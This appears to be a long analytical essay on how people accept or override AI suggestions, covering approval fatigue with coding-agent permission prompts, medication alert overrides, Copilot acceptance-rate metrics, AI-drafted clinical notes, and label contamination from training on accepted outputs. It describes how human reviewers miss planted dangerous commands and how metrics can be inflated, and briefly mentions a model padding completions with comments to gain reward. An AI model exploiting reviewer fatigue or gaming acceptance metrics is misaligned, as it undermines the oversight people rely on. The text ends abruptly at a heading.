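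Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, found that AI advice had much less influence on pension choices. They asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, again chosen at random. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. The comparable figure for the analysts, which also measures how much a change in the advice changed the outcome, is 72%. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference.

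The pension savers behaved more like people receiving ordinary human advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. The savers had committed to an allocation before seeing any advice and could compromise between the two, whereas the analysts had to pick one option. The analysts had also spent about an hour with an agent that did much of the work. Any of these could explain the difference, and the two experiments don't show which matters most.

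In decisions like these, both options are defensible, so no suggestion is wrong, whereas accepting a drug dose is either correct or a mistake even if nobody checks. *p*, *a* and *b* are therefore undefined here, and no correction can make the acceptance rate an estimate of accuracy. Acceptance could still show the expert's preference, which would be worth knowing, but the analysts would mostly have accepted the opposite suggestion if the coin had landed the other way. If a company stored their choices as examples of expert judgment, those examples would mostly reflect which suggestion the coin flip had selected.

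An organisation could randomise suggestions in the same way to find out how much its experts' acceptances reflect their own views. If the experts' choices stay the same when the suggestion changes, the choices are probably their own. This test does not require knowing the correct answer, but it measures only influence and cannot show whether an expert who resists the agent has chosen well.

Outside an experiment, the agent tends to favour the same options. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent no side to favour, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts at fifty organisations used that agent and followed it as readily, most of their reports would measure productivity in the same way and count the same farms. A reader comparing the reports would probably think fifty experts had independently reached the same conclusion.

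## How fatigue and effort change what people approve

The physicians who tested CORA only had to answer 16 questions. A programmer using a coding agent is trying to get work done while the agent repeatedly asks for permission to run a command or change a file, sometimes hundreds of times a day. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic, which both make AI agents, have each named it as a core vulnerability.

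### Permission prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through "reflexively rather than reviewing each command".

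The approval rate alone can't show whether a programmer is reviewing commands carefully. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks permission for something dangerous. A programmer who approves every safe command and blocks every dangerous one has an approval rate of 99.9%. A programmer who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%. The wrong-acceptance rate, *b*, is zero for the first programmer and 100% for the second, but it applies to so few prompts that their approval rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

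The 3% rejection rate is no better a measure of vigilance. In 1,000 prompts, users reject 30, and at most one of those can be the dangerous command, so they must have had some other reason for rejecting the other 29. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%, four percentage points below the 97% implied by a 3% rejection rate. That gap is forty times the 0.1-point difference between rejecting the one dangerous command and approving it.

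The rejected plans at least show that these users are willing to refuse. But a plan is easier to judge than a command, a task often has several reasonable plans, and rejecting one early takes little effort and tells the agent what you want. Perhaps users reject 39% of plans because those plans are not what they had in mind.

Even an alert programmer can find a command hard to assess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. To review it properly, the programmer would have to read the script.

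### One dangerous command

Anthropic also measured *b* directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, so *b* was 86.4%. About 17% blocked the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

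Fatigue probably explains part of the drop. But even early in a session, 83% of testers approved the command, so most of the failures had little to do with tiredness from approving prompts that day. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving commands with them from work. Others may have seen no reason to care because they were working with practice files in a test environment, not on their own projects. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

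The early and late results also came from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. People who read every prompt get through fewer of them, so the testers who had answered 50 or more may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. If careful testers blocked 20% of dangerous commands, hasty ones blocked 2%, and nobody changed during the session, a group that was five-sixths careful would block 17% and a group that was one-sixth careful would block 5%. Selection could explain the whole drop only if the two groups differed that much, which seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could explain a good part of it.

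The late group was probably small too. Anthropic did not publish the group sizes, but if the early testers had the highest blocking rate, the late group can't have been more than about 28% of the sample, or the overall rate would have been below 13.6%. At 28%, the late group would have had roughly 300 people, about 15 of whom blocked the command.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated reviewer, and poor human performance strengthens its case. We should therefore want more details, such as which command the testers saw and how the experimenters decided when to show it, though Anthropic's interest is no reason to doubt the count of 143. An experiment that randomly assigned testers to see the command after five prompts or after fifty would settle most doubts about fatigue.

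Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an independent experiment with people outside the software industry. In one group, 34 participants approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant during a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants approved 94% of the actions that the task required and 40% of those that went beyond it (96 of 238). Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would be happy with, so not all of these approvals were mistakes. Without that action, the figure is 32%.

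Either way, *b* was less than half of what Anthropic found. The unwanted actions were much more common, the prompts described them in plain language, and participants spent less than two and a half minutes on the decisions. A second group saw only ten prompts because a model had already allowed the other eight actions. This group approved 46% of the same seven actions, though it should have been more careful if only the number of prompts mattered. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, and the gap could be chance. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people automatically read prompts better when they see fewer of them.

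### What programmers report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that the constant clicking cancelled out the time the agent was supposed to save. But 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which means many respondents are at least trying to save their attention for the requests that matter.

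Some of the decline in care is deliberate. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular AI users said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake or when the system had been doing well. This can be sensible. If reading an approval prompt properly takes ten seconds and one in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, a programmer who catches every dangerous command will spend nearly three hours reading for each one. With good backups, they might reasonably decide that the reading isn't worth the time. But one interviewee said that when really busy, they might not notice they had stopped checking.

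A programmer who has approved the same kind of command forty times may have concluded that it is safe, or may have stopped reading after the tenth, and the approvals look the same in the log either way. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. An agent that learned from repeated approvals to stop asking would be treating them that way.

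Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions more closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, not a significant difference. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. People who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

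All of these figures are people's own reports of their attention, and may well overstate it. In a programming experiment after the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants were often highly confident while missing faults that produced no visible failure.

### When a correction means more work

Tired people find every task harder, but experimenters can also change how much effort a task takes. Beck and colleagues did this in their experiment with emissions figures, in which 2,784 participants each reviewed ten proposed figures. A randomly chosen half only had to mark which figures were wrong, while the other half also had to find the correct figure and type it in. The researchers scored the last seven answers, for which four of the proposed figures were wrong and three were correct.

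People who had to type corrections made fewer of them. They accepted more of the wrong figures, but also more of the correct ones, an effect not mentioned in the paper's abstract. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared in a regression adjusting for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues describe the reluctance to report errors as "a weak tendency".

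The extra typing therefore raised both *a* and *b*, so the acceptance rate went up although the suggestions were the same. Because accuracy didn't fall and there were four wrong figures for every three correct ones, *a* must have risen by at least a third more than *b*. The extra typing discouraged people from changing correct figures more than it discouraged them from fixing wrong ones.

The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help. Making errors easier to correct will do little for people who don't understand what is wrong.

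The experiment was also short, and the extra work was light. A physician who rejects a drafted reply may have to spend minutes writing a new one, and may face the same choice eighty times a day. The effect could easily be larger for physicians, much as pathologists relied more on their model when they had only ten seconds per image. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them, so that nobody creates more work for themselves by finding an error.

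### Medication alerts

Physicians who order drugs electronically have the opposite problem, since fatigue leads them to dismiss the software's warnings. When a warning appears, they can either override it or change the order, and overriding is usually quicker. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue as "declining physician responsiveness to a particular type of alert" with repeated exposure.

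Override rates are high. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of them. Inpatient orders there set off more than three alerts per medication.

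But a high override rate, like a high approval rate, can come from careful people, who would override most alerts if most were useless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports a review of 382 medication alerts, of which only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. A physician who judged every alert correctly would override 92.7% of them, and one who never read them would override 100%. The researchers had picked 20 alerts that physicians often overrode, expecting them to be poor, so alerts in general are probably better.

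Researchers have to review patients' charts to find out whether overrides are justified. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for alerts about interactions between two drugs. Each study set its own criteria, which may account for some of the spread. At the Saudi hospitals, the overrides that reviewers most often judged inappropriate were those of allergy alerts. Poly and colleagues, though, suggest revising allergy alerts first because so many overrides of them are justified. Since the findings vary this much, a hospital will have to review its own charts to learn whether its physicians are ignoring good advice.

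Some evidence suggests that overriding alerts can become a habit. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number of alerts per visit rose. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that false alarms can create, causing clinicians to miss the real warnings among them.

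Physicians still accept many alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about a group of common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Physicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, as the published counts imply, about 4% for everyone else. This difference looks much more like a judgment that the patient had already tolerated the drug than like a reflex, whether or not the judgment was right.

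### The cheapest response

If tired people choose whichever response takes the least effort, the design of the software determines whether fatigue raises or lowers acceptance. A programmer who approves 97% of an agent's requests and a physician who overrides 95% of a computer's warnings may both be pressing the button that lets them get on with their work, whether or not they trust the software.

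| Suggestion | Cheapest response | Likely effect of fatigue on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent asks to run a command | Approve it | Rises |
| A model proposes a figure, and rejecting it means typing another | Leave it | Rises |
| Prescribing software warns about a drug | Override the warning | Falls |
| An editor suggests the next lines of code | Press Tab if they look right, otherwise keep typing | Could go either way |

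In all of these cases, fatigue moves *a* and *b* in the same direction and brings them closer together, which makes the acceptance rate less informative. This explanation fits the evidence, but the evidence comes from comparing different people doing different jobs. A better test would randomly vary which response needs the extra click for one group of physicians, both early and late in a shift.

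### Long watches and rare targets

In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a clock face in small steps for two hours and reported occasional double steps. They noticed fewer double steps after the first half-hour. The participants had no requests to approve, so long monitoring can reduce detection even without a habit of clicking "yes".

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like screening luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the pictures contained one, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there", because that is nearly always the right answer. This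 may partly explain why radiologists caught more cancers in the set of mammograms that contained unusually many.

Some of these misses are closer to slips of the hand. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and the extra misses of rare targets largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that people still missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their last answer. An "undo" button might similarly help with commands that an agent can reverse, but it wouldn't help a programmer who has mistakenly approved the deletion of a database with no backup.

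The rarity of unwanted actions may also be one reason *b* was 40% in Yan's experiment and 86% in Anthropic's. Seven of Yan's 18 test actions were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Dangerous commands are probably even rarer at work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue. This could work well for drafted replies. If a hospital's physicians use 15% of drafts in the morning and 30% in the late afternoon, and the messages are much the same, better drafts do not explain the increase. The hospital would still not know which rate was closer to a careful physician's.

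If tired programmers approved more dangerous commands, their overall approval rate would barely change. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and they block 5% of those instead of 17%, the overall rate rises by 0.012 percentage points, or one extra approval in about 8,300 prompts. A company would have to plant dangerous prompts among the real ones to notice the change.

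## Acceptance rates in coding and clinical products

Companies were counting acceptances well before coding agents began asking for permission to run commands. The practice spread with code completion, in which an editor shows suggestions in grey text. Hospitals now similarly count how often clinicians use drafted messages. In both fields, some organisations have also started measuring how much of the accepted text users keep.

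### How acceptance became the standard measure

Developers of earlier completion tools tracked a "click-through rate", which was 10% for one of them. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) gave the measure its best-known empirical support. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub wanted to know which events logged by Copilot best reflected its value to programmers. Automatic grading couldn't answer this question because there are many acceptable ways to complete a long piece of code.

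Researchers emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 survey responses to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements about working with Copilot, such as that it helped them finish tasks faster or stay in the flow, and the researchers averaged the answers into a productivity score. These programmers accepted about 27% of the suggestions they saw. Acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with the score, the strongest of any measure the researchers tried.

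Acceptance rate correlated weakly with the score, accounting for about 6% of its variation. It narrowly beat the share of suggestions that programmers accepted and left mostly unchanged for 30 seconds, which had a correlation of 0.23. Ziegler and colleagues recommended acceptance rate for coarse monitoring and for comparing small changes to a model, but not as the only test of quality.

By 2025, acceptance rate was at the top of many engineering leaders' dashboards, according to LeadDev's *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025). Executives interviewed for the article said companies tracked it because they were paying for the tools and wanted to know whether anyone used them, and because it was easy to collect and seemed to allow comparisons between products. Several of the executives had become wary of it. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog worried that programmers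 under pressure to look efficient would accept suggestions to keep their numbers up. Laura Tacho of DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, advised against using it as a key productivity signal and left it out of a measurement framework she co-wrote.

### Feeling productive and being right

The correlation between acceptance rate and perceived productivity does not show that accepted code is correct. Only one of the 12 survey statements was about code quality, and the same programmers supplied both the acceptance data and the survey answers. A programmer who rarely notices bugs will accept more suggestions and probably feel less frustrated, so a high wrong-acceptance rate, *b*, could raise both acceptance and perceived productivity.

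A less noticed result in the study supports this concern. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with programmers' scores for how productive they felt. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough template can help more than a correct but obvious line, which seems right. But it also means that the score is a weak measure of how often the suggestions were correct. Their own example of a high acceptance rate that doesn't reflect value is a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident.

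In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 people, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve programming tasks. Some worked alone, some with autocomplete and some with a chat assistant. A task counted as finished only when the code passed tests that the participants couldn't see. How often people accepted suggestions or copied code from chat tracked how helpful they found the assistant, but didn't reliably track how well they performed. Only three models supplied autocomplete, so the study is weak evidence about whether acceptance rates can rank models. But it does suggest that the correlation Ziegler and colleagues found would not have held for measured performance.

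### What pressing Tab can mean

A programmer who accepts a suggestion may have read and approved it, may want something to edit, or may plan to check it later. The log entry is the same in each case, so Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked programmers which it was. Twenty-one people completed a coding task with Copilot, then immediately watched a recording of their session and labelled each stretch with one of 12 activities, such as checking a suggestion or writing new code. They accepted 34% of the suggestions.

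The programmers labelled 61 stretches as "deferring thought", meaning that they accepted a suggestion without fully checking it and planned to check it afterwards. There were roughly 350 acceptances, so that could be about one in six. Some programmers accepted the code to see it with its usual colours instead of in grey. Others couldn't judge it yet, because Copilot often suggested code line by line. In one example, it proposed a line that called a function named "cost", which it suggested only a few lines later.

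Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. An edit doesn't prove that the suggestion was wrong, since the programmer may only have wanted a starting point, but a gap that large suggests that many of the deferred acceptances were not endorsements. Programmers checked the code immediately after 53% of deferrals, and may have checked the rest later or forgotten about it. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferral inflates acceptance rates.

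The acceptance rate also leaves out most of the work of checking. For deferred suggestions, the average checking time was about 3 seconds before the click and 15 seconds including later checks. A company that timed only how long suggestions stayed on screen would therefore underestimate how long its programmers spend checking them.

Rejections are just as ambiguous. Programmers accepted about 80% of the suggestions they were actively checking, but only 12% of those that appeared while they were thinking about what to write next and 11% of those that appeared while they were writing a comment to tell Copilot what they wanted. In the last two situations, they probably rejected most suggestions because they were busy. In the acceptance equation, both *a* and *b* depend on what the person is doing when the suggestion appears, which the log doesn't record.

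Acceptance rates also depend on who is working. American Copilot users in 2022 accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues found that the hour itself made little difference once they accounted for individual habits, so these figures don't show that people accept code more readily when tired or relaxed. People who usually coded at weekends accepted more, and weekday programmers accepted less than usual when they occasionally worked at a weekend. A company that wants to use acceptance rates to detect fatigue therefore needs to follow the same people through the day.

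### Fewer, shorter and easier suggestions

A company can raise its coding assistant's acceptance rate without helping programmers more. Suppose an assistant shows a programmer 100 suggestions in a day. Fifty are single lines of 20 characters, and the programmer accepts 40% of them. The other fifty are ten-line blocks of 200 characters, and the programmer accepts 20% of those. The company then tries three changes.

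| Version | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Characters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 30 | 30% | 2,400 |
| Hides the blocks | 50 | 20 | 40% | 400 |
| Shows a single line in place of each block | 100 | 40 | 40% | 800 |
| Offers each block one line at a time | 190 | 120 | 63% | 2,400 |

The first two changes raise the rate to 40% but remove most of the code the programmer used. The third supplies the same code but doubles the rate, because each accepted block now counts as ten acceptances while each rejected block still counts as one rejection. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 that cutting a suggestion in half would probably turn one acceptance into two.

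According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025), the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and users complained that the result didn't reflect what they needed. GitHub now also optimises for *accepted-and-retained characters*, the amount of suggested text that programmers accept and keep. It reported that a new model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

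Counting characters has the opposite weakness, since it can reward padding. A similar problem arose when GitHub used reinforcement learning to train the model to write valid, relevant and helpful code. An early version wrote overlong completions full of comments, and the company had to penalise unnecessary comments.

In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2024), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues tested whether ranking code suggestions by predicted acceptance favours short ones. They trained a model on Copilot logs to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. They then took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used the model to rate the fragments. Every fragment was a correct beginning, so it would usually make sense to offer the whole solution. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the top-rated fragment ended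 within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was only the first token, a word or part of one. Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, which could explain part of this result.

The same researchers used logs from 535 programmers to test what would happen if Copilot hid suggestions that programmers were likely to reject. They found that it could hide 52.9% of suggestions, 91.3% of which would have been rejected. They estimated that this would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but said that the estimate was probably too high. It is too high, partly because of an arithmetic error. Out of every 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The filter would hide 529, including 46 that they would have accepted, leaving 179 acceptances out of 471, or 38%. The published formula subtracts about 10 acceptances instead of 46.

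Even an acceptance rate of 38% is a rise of more than two-thirds, yet programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they would have used. The filter also spares them 483 suggestions they didn't want, which may well make up for the loss. Knowing whether it does requires weighing the time saved against the lost suggestions, but the acceptance rate reflects only the filter's benefit.

GitHub has since made a similar trade-off in a released product. Its "next edit suggestions" propose changes to existing code, and in 2025 users complained that they were too frequent. GitHub reported how each new version compared with the previous one.

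| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The last column multiplies the other two, assuming both are relative changes. On that assumption, the November model had the largest gain in acceptance rate but slightly reduced the number of edits that programmers accepted. It was probably still an improvement for people who found the suggestions distracting, since they also hid suggestions less often. But a customer who heard only that acceptance had risen by a quarter might reasonably expect more accepted edits.

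### Accepted and kept

Programmers often delete code they have accepted, a problem that measuring retention solves. The average respondent in Ziegler and colleagues' survey accepted 504 suggestions in four weeks. Of these, 329 were unchanged after 30 seconds and 241 after ten minutes. Another 141 had changed by less than a third after ten minutes, measured by *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. So within ten minutes, programmers had deleted or substantially rewritten about a quarter of the suggestions they accepted.

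Measuring retention also accounts for most cases where users accept a suggestion first and check it later, as long as they do so before the measurement. In the 2022 study, Mozannar and colleagues recommended counting the accepted suggestions that remain in the code after a period such as ten minutes.

Retained suggestions can also include errors that nobody noticed. Suppose a programmer accepts 100 suggestions, 20 of which are wrong, then finds and deletes eight of the wrong ones within ten minutes. Retention is 92%, and 13% of the retained suggestions are wrong, down from 20%. A second programmer accepts the same 100 suggestions and checks nothing, so retention is 100% and 20% of the retained suggestions are wrong. Retention lowers *b* only by the errors that people catch in time, so an organisation that compared programmers by retention would rank the second above the first.

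Waiting longer gives people more time to find errors, but also to change the code for other reasons. A programmer may delete a correct function a month later because the customer no longer wants the feature. A wrong calculation in a file that nobody opens could remain unchanged for years.

Before releasing a model, GitHub runs its suggestions in real code repositories to see whether the software still builds and passes its tests, and has a language model and its own engineers judge them. After release, the measures GitHub names are about behaviour and speed, including retained characters, acceptance, how often suggestions appear and how quickly they arrive. The correctness checks therefore cover the cases GitHub chose to test, while the evidence from real work mostly shows what programmers did with the code.

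### Drafted messages and clinical notes

Published use rates for AI-drafted patient messages vary widely, partly because hospitals define use differently. The 20% average at Stanford also combines groups with very different rates. Garcia and colleagues found that primary care pharmacists used 44% of the available drafts, while physicians and other practitioners in the same clinics used 15%. The pharmacists may have received more routine questions or liked the drafts better.

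The Stanford results also resemble the Copilot survey in one respect. Clinicians reported less mental burden and exhaustion after five weeks with the drafts, but the time they spent on replies did not change significantly. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group, so the drafts may not have caused the improvement. Still, people can value an assistant that saves them no time, and a use rate may partly reflect how much they value it.

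*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of an AI draft physicians kept after choosing to start from it. At a Dutch hospital, 100 physicians sent 919 replies and started from the draft in 58% of them, nearly three times the Stanford rate. By the main measure of word overlap, they kept more than a tenth of the draft in only 43% of the replies they started this way, or 25% of all replies. Orthopaedic surgeons started from the draft every time and kept more than a tenth of it in 41% of their replies.

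The researchers suggest that some physicians clicked on the draft by accident and then deleted it. The 25% is approximate, because a second measure gave a median overlap of 58% for the drafts that the first classed as almost entirely discarded. Depending on the definition, the hospital could report that its physicians used a quarter of the drafts or more than half.

Edit distance is now a common way to refine these figures, but it has the same limitation as retained characters. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. The vendor calculated how much of each draft the physician kept. In the 960 notes with data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unedited.

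Most of the drafts were good, as those figures suggest, but physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and found that 5.3% contained at least one that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another gave the wrong dose of a medicine. Correcting a dose might change one word in a 300-word note, or 0.3% of the text, while a physician who dislikes the scribe's style could rewrite half the note without changing any facts.

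The differences between specialties also fit the idea that editing often reflects how a physician likes to write. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% of the words, although all 26 drafts they rated received a perfect quality score. Family doctors changed 8%, and some of their drafts scored less than half of the maximum. This is a hint at most, because the pilot included only three ear, nose and throat doctors, and the ratings and editing figures came from partly different notes.

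The two sets of figures can't show how many serious errors reached patients' records. If physicians had decided which notes to edit without regard to errors, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have contained a serious error and gone unedited. The actual number was presumably lower, but physicians may also have edited other notes and left the error in, as those in Biro and colleagues' experiment sometimes did. Taylor and colleagues propose watching for changes in the share of unedited notes. A sudden rise could mean that physicians had stopped reading carefully or that the drafts had improved.

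Some researchers ask clinicians directly how much editing a draft would need. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of how much editing was needed, drafts from the medical records company Epic received an average rating of 2.4, compared with 1.5 and 1.4 for two systems that the hospital managed itself. Hiding the source keeps loyalty to a product from affecting the ratings, and asking about effort separates drafts that are ready to send from those that are only a starting point. But a convincing wrong answer would seem to need no editing, and the researchers note that they did not establish clinical safety.

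### What customers see in 2026

GitHub still includes acceptance rate on the dashboard it gives companies that buy Copilot. The dashboard now also shows newer measures, including how many lines of code AI added or deleted and what share of them came from agents. Another dashboard compares how many pull requests, or proposed sets of code changes, frequent and occasional Copilot users complete each month. Copilot does not necessarily cause any difference between the groups, because programmers who write more code may also use Copilot more.

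None of these dashboards shows how much accepted code is correct or how much of it programmers keep, although GitHub uses the second measure to choose its own models. Acceptance rate also covers a shrinking part of the work, because agents write directly into a programmer's files and the dashboard counts those lines even though nobody pressed Tab to accept them.

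## What happens when models are trained on accepted suggestions

A mistaken acceptance misleads anyone who reads the acceptance figures on a dashboard, and if the company also trains on its acceptance data, it can change how the next model behaves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the person supervising an AI system now has to prevent unintended harm, authorise important actions and supply data for further training. A tired programmer who approves a dangerous command therefore lets the harm happen and gives the company a training example that labels the command as one a user wanted.

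Companies can train a model on accepted suggestions by saving them as examples of correct work or by rewarding the model whenever an operator accepts one. Saved examples pass on the errors that operators missed. A reward can do more harm, because it favours whatever operators tend to accept, including errors they don't notice.

### Accepted suggestions as training examples

Suppose the second hospital in the earlier example wants to train a new assistant on the drafts that its physicians accepted. As before, 80% of the drafts are correct, and physicians accept 95% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones. So 80.9% of the training examples are correct, compared with 80% if the hospital had used every draft. If the physicians accepted only half of the wrong drafts, 88.4% of the examples would be correct.

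Each round of review multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong examples by *a*/*b*, which is 1.06 when *b* is 90% and 1.9 when it is 50%. If every new model were exactly as accurate as its training examples, and the physicians' habits never changed, the hospital would need 15 rounds of retraining to raise accuracy from 80% to 90% with *b* at 90%, and two rounds with *b* at 50%.

Even two rounds is optimistic, because *b* would probably not stay at 50%. Suppose half of the wrong drafts contain an obvious error and half a subtle one, and physicians accept 10% of the first kind and 90% of the second. After one round, nine in ten of the remaining errors are subtle, and *b* has risen to 82%. Accuracy rises from 80% to 88.4% in the first round, but only to 89.8% and 90.4% in the next two, because physicians miss most of the errors that remain.

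Real models don't copy the error rate of their examples so exactly, and a model may be more accurate than its examples if their errors are random. But if physicians regularly fail to catch the same outdated dosing advice, the examples will consistently contain it and the model will learn it.

### Label contamination

*Label contamination* occurs when an assistant's own mistakes enter the records that people later use as correct answers. It affects testing as well as training. Suppose an assistant proposes one diagnosis for each of 1,000 X-rays, with the same accuracy and acceptance rates as at the second hospital. Suppose also that radiologists who reject a wrong diagnosis always record the right one.

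| Assistant's suggestion | X-rays | Diagnosis in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the radiologist accepts it | 760 | Right |
| Correct, but the radiologist rejects it | 40 | Wrong |
| Wrong, but the radiologist accepts it | 180 | Wrong |
| Wrong, and the radiologist rejects it | 20 | Right |

If the hospital tests the assistant against these records, it will match 940 of them and appear to be 94% accurate, but that figure is just the acceptance rate. A new model that diagnosed every X-ray correctly would match only 780 records and score 78%, so the hospital would keep the old one.

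*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found this kind of inflation in an experiment with 410 annotators. The annotators read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccine decisions in New York, and marked which themes each excerpt contained. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

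People who saw suggestions readily accepted them, which significantly changed the labels. When the researchers scored the same models against the assisted labels, measured performance rose significantly. The themes are partly a matter of judgment, so we can't conclude that the assisted labels were worse. But a developer who compared scores from the two sets of labels would see an apparent improvement even though the models had not changed.

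The usual signs of careful work would not have exposed the problem. Annotators with suggestions were generally more confident than those without, and they failed comprehension checks no more often. But the checks used excerpts on which nearly everyone agreed, and suggestions probably have the most influence on ambiguous ones. Annotators also took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 91 seconds on a New York excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, though part of the extra time went on rating the suggestions.

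### Reports written by earlier models

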